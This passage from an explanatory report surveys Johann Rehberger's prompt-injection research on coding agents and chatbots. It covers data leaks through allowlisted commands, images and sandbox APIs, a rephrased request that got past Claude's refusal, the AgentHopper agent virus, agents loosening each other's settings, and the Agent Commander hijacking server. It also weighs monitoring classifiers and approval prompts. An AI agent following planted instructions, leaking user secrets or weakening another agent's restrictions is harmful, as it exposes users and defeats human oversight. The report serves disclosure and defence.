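Even when the agent can't disable approval prompts, they work only if the user pays attention. The Stack reports that Michael Stepankin, a researcher at GitHub, tested several models against planted text in Copilot. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted best, but Stepankin could still trick it reliably, and he concluded that the approval prompts had to stay.

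### A leak through permitted commands

Too many approval prompts make a tool tiresome to use, so vendors exempt actions that look harmless. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had a built-in list of commands it could run without asking. Rehberger found the list in the program's code and asked Claude to look for weaknesses in it. Claude pointed to four commands for checking network connections.

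Such a command has to look up the server's address, and the lookup sends the server's name to whoever runs the domain. If planted text gets the agent to put a password in that name, whoever runs the domain receives the password. According to Embrace The Red's *Claude Code*, Claude refused Rehberger's direct requests to do this, but he found a less obvious wording that worked and let him extract login keys from a project without a confirmation prompt appearing.

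Rehberger reported the leak on 26 May 2025 and suggested removing the four commands from the list. Anthropic released a fix in version 1.0.4, which most users received automatically, and told him on 6 June that it had closed the flaw. *CVE-2025-55284 Detail*, from the US standards institute NIST, gives a severity of 7.1 and lists the cause as "an overly broad allowlist". Amazon Q Developer had the same weakness. Amazon fixed it too, but didn't issue an advisory until October and never issued a CVE.

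A similar mistake later appeared in another part of Claude Code. Vulners' *CVE-2026-54316 Claude Code* describes a leak through its web-reading tool, which could open any page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face without asking. Anyone, including an attacker, can publish there. The flaw affected versions up to 2.1.163.

### From one agent to several

Rehberger ended the Month of AI Bugs with AgentHopper, a demonstration virus that spread between coding agents. One planted text contained separate instructions for Copilot, Amp, Amazon Q Developer and Kiro. An agent that followed them ran a program that copied the text into the programmer's other projects, where a colleague's agent might read it next. Embrace The Red's *AgentHopper* stresses that the vendors had patched all four flaws it exploited before he published, and that he built in a safety switch that required his approval for each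 project. He called writing it with an AI coding tool "scary simple". He advised programmers to protect their login keys with passphrases and restrict who can change a project's main branch, so that malware can't publish altered code unnoticed.

AgentHopper needed a person to ask an agent about the infected code. Companies also run coding agents automatically, for instance whenever someone reports a bug, and Rehberger warned that this would let such a virus spread without anyone's help. Underhill (2026) reports in *Black Hat 2026* that researchers from Novee disclosed flaws in coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in August 2026. Because of these flaws, one untrusted GitHub issue could compromise an automated workflow.

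In September 2025 Rehberger described cross-agent privilege escalation, in which one agent loosens the restrictions on another. Willison (2025) notes that some vendors had by then stopped their agents from editing their own settings, but two agents on the same computer, such as Copilot and Claude Code, could still edit each other's settings. Rehberger thinks this is hard to get fixed because each vendor looks after only its own agent. Kaplan (2026), in *Privilege Escalation via Confused Deputies in Coding Agents*, discovered the technique independently and found that it still worked in March 2026.

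That month Rehberger also presented Agent Commander, a server he used to give hijacked agents tasks in plain language. He tested it with OpenClaw, Kimi Claw and NanoClaw, personal assistants that can act on a computer and, depending on the setup, read email. An intruder usually has to send a compromised machine exact commands, but Rehberger could ask for a result, such as a picture of the user's inbox, and leave the agent to work out how to get it.

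The agents were unreliable, though. Embrace The Red's *Agent Commander* reports that some carried out only part of their instructions, one eventually stopped following them, and another detected the tampering when it summarised its own notes for the day. Rehberger expects this unreliability to frustrate attackers, but he also worries that attackers who can't predict what a hijacked agent will do can't limit the damage. He did not release the tool.

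## How have vendors responded, and what has the blog changed?

Rehberger kept Agent Commander to himself, but he publishes most of what he finds. He normally follows responsible disclosure, reporting a flaw privately to the vendor and allowing time for a fix before he publishes. If the vendor doesn't respond, declines to act or misses the deadline, he publishes anyway.

Rehberger argues for publishing unfixed flaws because people can't protect themselves from a risk nobody has told them about. Publicity can also prompt a vendor to act when a private report did not. But attackers read the same posts, and users are exposed while a flaw has no fix, so he sometimes leaves out the exact text of an attack and adds advice on reducing the risk. Leaving out the text probably slows casual imitators more than skilled attackers, who may need only the idea.

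### Disputes over what counts as a vulnerability

In late 2024 Rehberger tested Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI. He reports in *Security ProbLLMs in xAI's Grok* that Grok loaded images from any server in the iPhone app of the social network X. An attacker could therefore plant text that made Grok leak a chat through an image address, as was once possible with ChatGPT. The web version did not have this flaw.

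During Rehberger's tests, xAI began adding the user's name, handle and region to Grok's system prompt. This gave attackers more data to steal and let them target specific users. In one demonstration, Grok summarised a PDF about Einstein correctly for one user but told Rehberger that Einstein was born in Seattle and had said the earth was flat.

xAI at first said it could not reproduce the image leak. A few weeks later Rehberger's original demonstration stopped working, so he found a way around the change and confirmed it with three volunteers. xAI closed all his reports as "Informational" and saw no practical impact. Rehberger answered that leaking someone's messages and IP address is plainly a vulnerability and that only its severity is open to debate. Other vendors' conduct supports him. Microsoft and Google had fixed similar leaks in 2023, and in December 2024 Anthropic fixed one in Claude's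 iPhone app, as Willison noted.

Within about two days of Rehberger's post, xAI stopped Grok from putting the chat history and username in the first image address. The fix was partial because Grok still loaded images from any server and might leak data later in the conversation. The separate Grok app that xAI released in January 2025 had the same flaw. In August 2026, the company Adversa AI found a different leak, in which encrypted instructions in web content could make Grok reveal names, locations and chat histories. xAI had not fixed it at the time, according to the OECD's *Grok AI Vulnerability Enables Encrypted Data Exfiltration Attack* (2026).

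Google accepted that the flaws in Antigravity, its code editor with a built-in agent, were real but would not pay for reports of them. It released Antigravity in November 2025, having developed it from Windsurf after paying some $2.4 billion to license the code. Rehberger had reported flaws to Windsurf that May, so he checked whether Antigravity had them too. Embrace The Red's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE* describes five problems, several of them inherited from Windsurf. By default, the agent decided which commands were safe to run without asking the user. It also followed instructions written in invisible characters and called connected tools without approval. It could leak a project's passwords through its web-reading tool or through images.

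After researchers began reporting such problems, Google published a list of known issues. A commenter on Hacker News quoted Google's admission that the agent "can be influenced to run malicious commands" and that nothing enforced its caution with sensitive files. Google said it was working on fixes and would not pay rewards for these issues. Its general policy already ruled out rewards for problems it knew about (Google, 2023). Its later AI reward programme excluded prompt injection, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*.

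A company has good reason not to pay for information it already has, and a public list helps users more than a quietly closed report. But neither point explains why Google released a product with flaws that Rehberger had publicly described three months earlier. He guessed that the release had surprised Google's security team.

Google did pay for a later Antigravity flaw. Pillar Security reported it on 6 January 2026, and Google patched it on 28 February, according to CyberScoop. The flaw bypassed Secure Mode, a setting cautious users would choose for protection. *The Space Race* (Magid and Kupchik, 2026) reports that Google fixed three other issues but left two unfixed because it did not think they crossed a security boundary. Google seems more willing to act when an attack defeats a promised protection than when an agent misuses powers it already has.

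Anthropic and Rehberger first disagreed about how to classify a flaw in Claude's code sandbox. In 2025 Anthropic gave the sandbox network access, limited by default to a short list of addresses for installing software. The list also included Anthropic's own API, which accepts file uploads, and the sandbox did not check whose account received them. Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* explains that instructions planted in a document could therefore make Claude save one of the user's earlier chats and send it to an attacker's Anthropic account, up to 30 megabytes at a time.

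Rehberger reported this on 25 October 2025. Anthropic closed the report an hour later as out of scope, calling it a model safety issue. OpenAI had also classified his first report on ChatGPT's memory as a model safety issue. Rehberger objected, "Safety protects you from accidents. Security protects you from adversaries." Anthropic's documentation warned that Claude could leak data and advised users to stop it if they saw it using data unexpectedly, but Rehberger thought users would reasonably assume the default setting was safe.

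Rehberger published within five days of the report but withheld the exact attack text. On 30 October, Anthropic told him that such leaks were in scope after all and that it had closed the report because of a process error.

Rehberger had suggested letting the sandbox reach only the logged-in user's account. In January 2026 the company PromptArmor used the same route to extract files from Cowork, Anthropic's assistant for office work, as Willison reported. Reclassifying the report had evidently not closed the route everywhere. Anthropic then acknowledged the risk and promised changes to Cowork, according to *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via Prompt Injection* (Apostol, 2026).

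### The normalization of deviance

In December 2025 Rehberger placed such decisions in a wider argument in his essay *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*. The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the phrase "normalization of deviance" to describe how an organisation comes to accept unsafe practices because they have not yet caused a disaster. The standard example is the loss of the space shuttle Challenger.

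The essay's first premise is that a model's output is unreliable, especially under attack. Rehberger had tested this in July 2024 on GPT-4o mini, which OpenAI had trained to rank a developer's instructions above other text. Common injections still worked, and he concluded that developers could not depend on those instructions for security. Models have become much harder to fool since then, but nobody has shown that one will always resist injection.

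His second premise is that companies increasingly let this output trigger actions with real consequences. Under Antigravity's default setting, for example, the model decided which commands needed approval, even though an attacker might be steering it.

In a passage Willison quotes, Rehberger argues that companies "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security". Each month without a successful attack makes it easier to drop another human check, so the danger grows as people worry less about it.

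The third premise is the hardest to establish because it concerns what people inside companies believe, and Rehberger is judging from outside. A lack of incidents is also some evidence of safety if capable attackers have tried and failed, but much weaker evidence if few have tried. Willison shared the worry and wondered whether anyone would care about prompt injection before it caused serious economic harm.

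Some of the best evidence for Rehberger's view comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with those prompts switched off.

### Can measured risk justify the use of agents?

Anthropic presents these figures as a reason to replace the prompts. In effect, it replies to Rehberger's essay by arguing that no safeguard is perfect, but that a company can combine several, measure what gets past them and compare the result with what people do now.

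In Claude Code's auto mode, an automated classifier checks each action and is meant to block any that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. A separate check scans incoming content for injected instructions. On 14 August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on several paid plans, citing four sets of results.

| Test | Result for comparison | Result with auto mode |
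|---|---|---|
| One dangerous command shown to each of 1,053 paid testers | People blocked 13.6% | Blocked 89% |
| Real sessions already flagged for review, May to June 2026 | 6.3% of manually approved sessions contained serious harm the user had not requested | 2.4% |
| Artificial attacks by the safety company Apollo Research | Missed 12% before improvements | Missed 7% after improvements |
| 720 injection attempts on each of three Claude models, by Trajectory Labs | 0.09% succeeded on average with no permission checks | None succeeded |

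The study of testers is strong evidence against relying on approval prompts. The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. However, they worked in an artificial environment and might have taken more care with their own files.

The injection test is less informative about auto mode, because the models resisted almost every attack even without it. Trajectory Labs had also developed the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, whereas a real attacker can keep adjusting an attack to the current product.

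The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* reports that in August 2026 Rehberger tried three variants of an attack on auto mode, five times each, and got the attacker's code to run in 60 to 80% of attempts. It also reports that Anthropic judged the feature to be working as designed. Fifteen runs are too few for a precise rate, but they do show that zero successes on a fixed set of attacks doesn't mean every attack will fail.

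A low average failure rate may also offer little protection against an attacker who can keep trying. If a check misses 7% of attacks and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of ten gets through is 1 − 0.93¹⁰, or about 52%. This is an illustration, not a forecast, because real attempts are not independent and Apollo designed its attacks to be unusually hard.

Anthropic's measurements partly answer the essay's concern, because the company tested auto mode instead of inferring safety from a lack of incidents. The results support using auto mode in place of hurriedly clicking through approval prompts, but not giving an unsupervised agent access to valuable secrets. Anthropic says that the risk remains and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

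### Limiting the damage

Rehberger advises assuming that some injections will succeed and limiting what they can do. He still starts from his 2023 rule that a model's output is untrusted. That includes its refusals, since an attacker may be able to get the model to comply anyway.

The principle of least privilege means giving an agent only the access its task requires. In the advice Willison reproduces, Rehberger tells programmers to keep home folders, login keys and cloud passwords away from their agents. Willison adds that if an agent needs a password, it should belong to a test account with a strict spending limit, which limits what an attacker could gain by stealing it.

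A sandbox, an isolated environment such as a container or virtual machine, protects the rest of the computer if the agent runs a malicious program. It does not protect anything placed inside it, so an agent with private files and an open internet connection can still leak those files. Network limits address this by restricting where the agent can send data, but they only work if the list of permitted addresses is well chosen. Antigravity's default list included a site where anyone can record incoming requests, and PromptArmor used it to steal passwords in a demonstration.

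Monitoring may catch attacks that get past the other defences. It works best when a person or program can stop the agent quickly, and it helps less when a single request can leak a password. For Antigravity, Embrace The Red also recommends human approval for destructive actions and automated scans for invisible characters.

Meta summarizes similar advice in its "Rule of Two", which a commenter on Hacker News quotes. In one session, an agent should have at most two of three abilities: reading untrusted content, accessing private data or sensitive systems, and changing things or communicating with the outside. If a task needs all three, a person should supervise the agent, or there should be another reliable check. The rule is easy to apply, but it doesn't let agents work unsupervised on many useful coding tasks.

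### Evidence of the blog's influence

Product fixes are the clearest evidence that Rehberger's work has had an effect. In June 2024, for example, he described a leak in GitHub Copilot Chat that GitHub had already closed by blocking images from untrusted domains. When a dated private report is followed by a change that stops the demonstrated attack, the report probably led to the change. Rehberger does not always deserve sole credit, because other researchers independently found some of the same flaws in Copilot and Antigravity.

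His work has also entered ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. MITRE, the non-profit that credited him for his work on stolen cookies, maintains it. MITRE (2023) announced new entries on generative AI in November 2023 and described them as "grounded in" several real cases. One of those cases was a "ChatGPT Plugin Privacy Leak", in which a malicious website could take over a chat and extract its history.

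MITRE's announcement does not name Rehberger, but the case in it closely matches ATLAS entry AML.CS0021, which PromptRiskDB's *ChatGPT Conversation Exfiltration* reproduces with credit to Embrace The Red. PromptRiskDB's *Hacking ChatGPT’s Memories with Prompt Injection* shows that a second entry, AML.CS0040, covers his work on ChatGPT's memory. If the announced case is AML.CS0021, his research helped shape the categories that security teams use. This is a more substantial effect than a citation, but it does not show that any team changed its defences.

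The evidence from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used security guidance, is weaker. Its list of the ten main risks for LLM applications puts prompt injection first and links to Rehberger's posts on ChatGPT plugins. The people who wrote the list therefore knew his work, but the list might have been the same without it, particularly as Greshake, Willison and others were writing about the same problem.

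Willison has done much to bring the blog to programmers' attention. He has tagged 19 posts with Rehberger's name and calls him "one of the most credible prompt injection researchers active today". After reading about agents that loosen each other's restrictions, Willison wrote that he needed to start routinely running such tools in a locked-down container. This is a small sign that the blog influences practice, though he was describing an intention.

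Rehberger has also presented his findings at security conferences, including the Chaos Communication Congress in Germany, Black Hat Europe and DEF CON. There he showed his demonstrations to people who build and defend these products. The invitations to speak are evidence of his reputation, but they don't show that the software has become safer.

In September 2026 Microsoft described a phishing campaign that used the invisible characters of ASCII smuggling, a technique Rehberger had publicised. Its researchers had built a search for emails with hidden instructions to AI assistants. At first the search also picked up the emoji flags of England, Scotland and Wales, which legitimately contain the same characters. With those flags excluded, it found about 21,000 matches on 8 February 2026 and more than 1.3 million the next day. The heavy traffic lasted about three months and almost stopped at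 weekends.

In the emails that the researchers sampled, the senders had put an invisible character inside words such as "funding", so that a person would see the normal word but a filter searching for it might not recognise it. Spammers have long done this with other invisible characters. The emails contained no instructions to AI, but Microsoft attributes the new choice of characters to the attention they had received in AI security research. Its researchers used Rehberger's ASCII Smuggler tool to illustrate how the characters work.

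This gives some support to the concern that publication teaches attackers, but it doesn't show that the phishers got the idea from Rehberger, and Goodside had demonstrated the characters before him. The trick seems to have helped the phishers little against Microsoft's filters. Other defences, such as checks on the sender's reputation, flagged over 99% of the messages without needing to detect the characters. Microsoft advises removing the characters before any filter or AI assistant reads an email, much as Rehberger advised developers in 2024.
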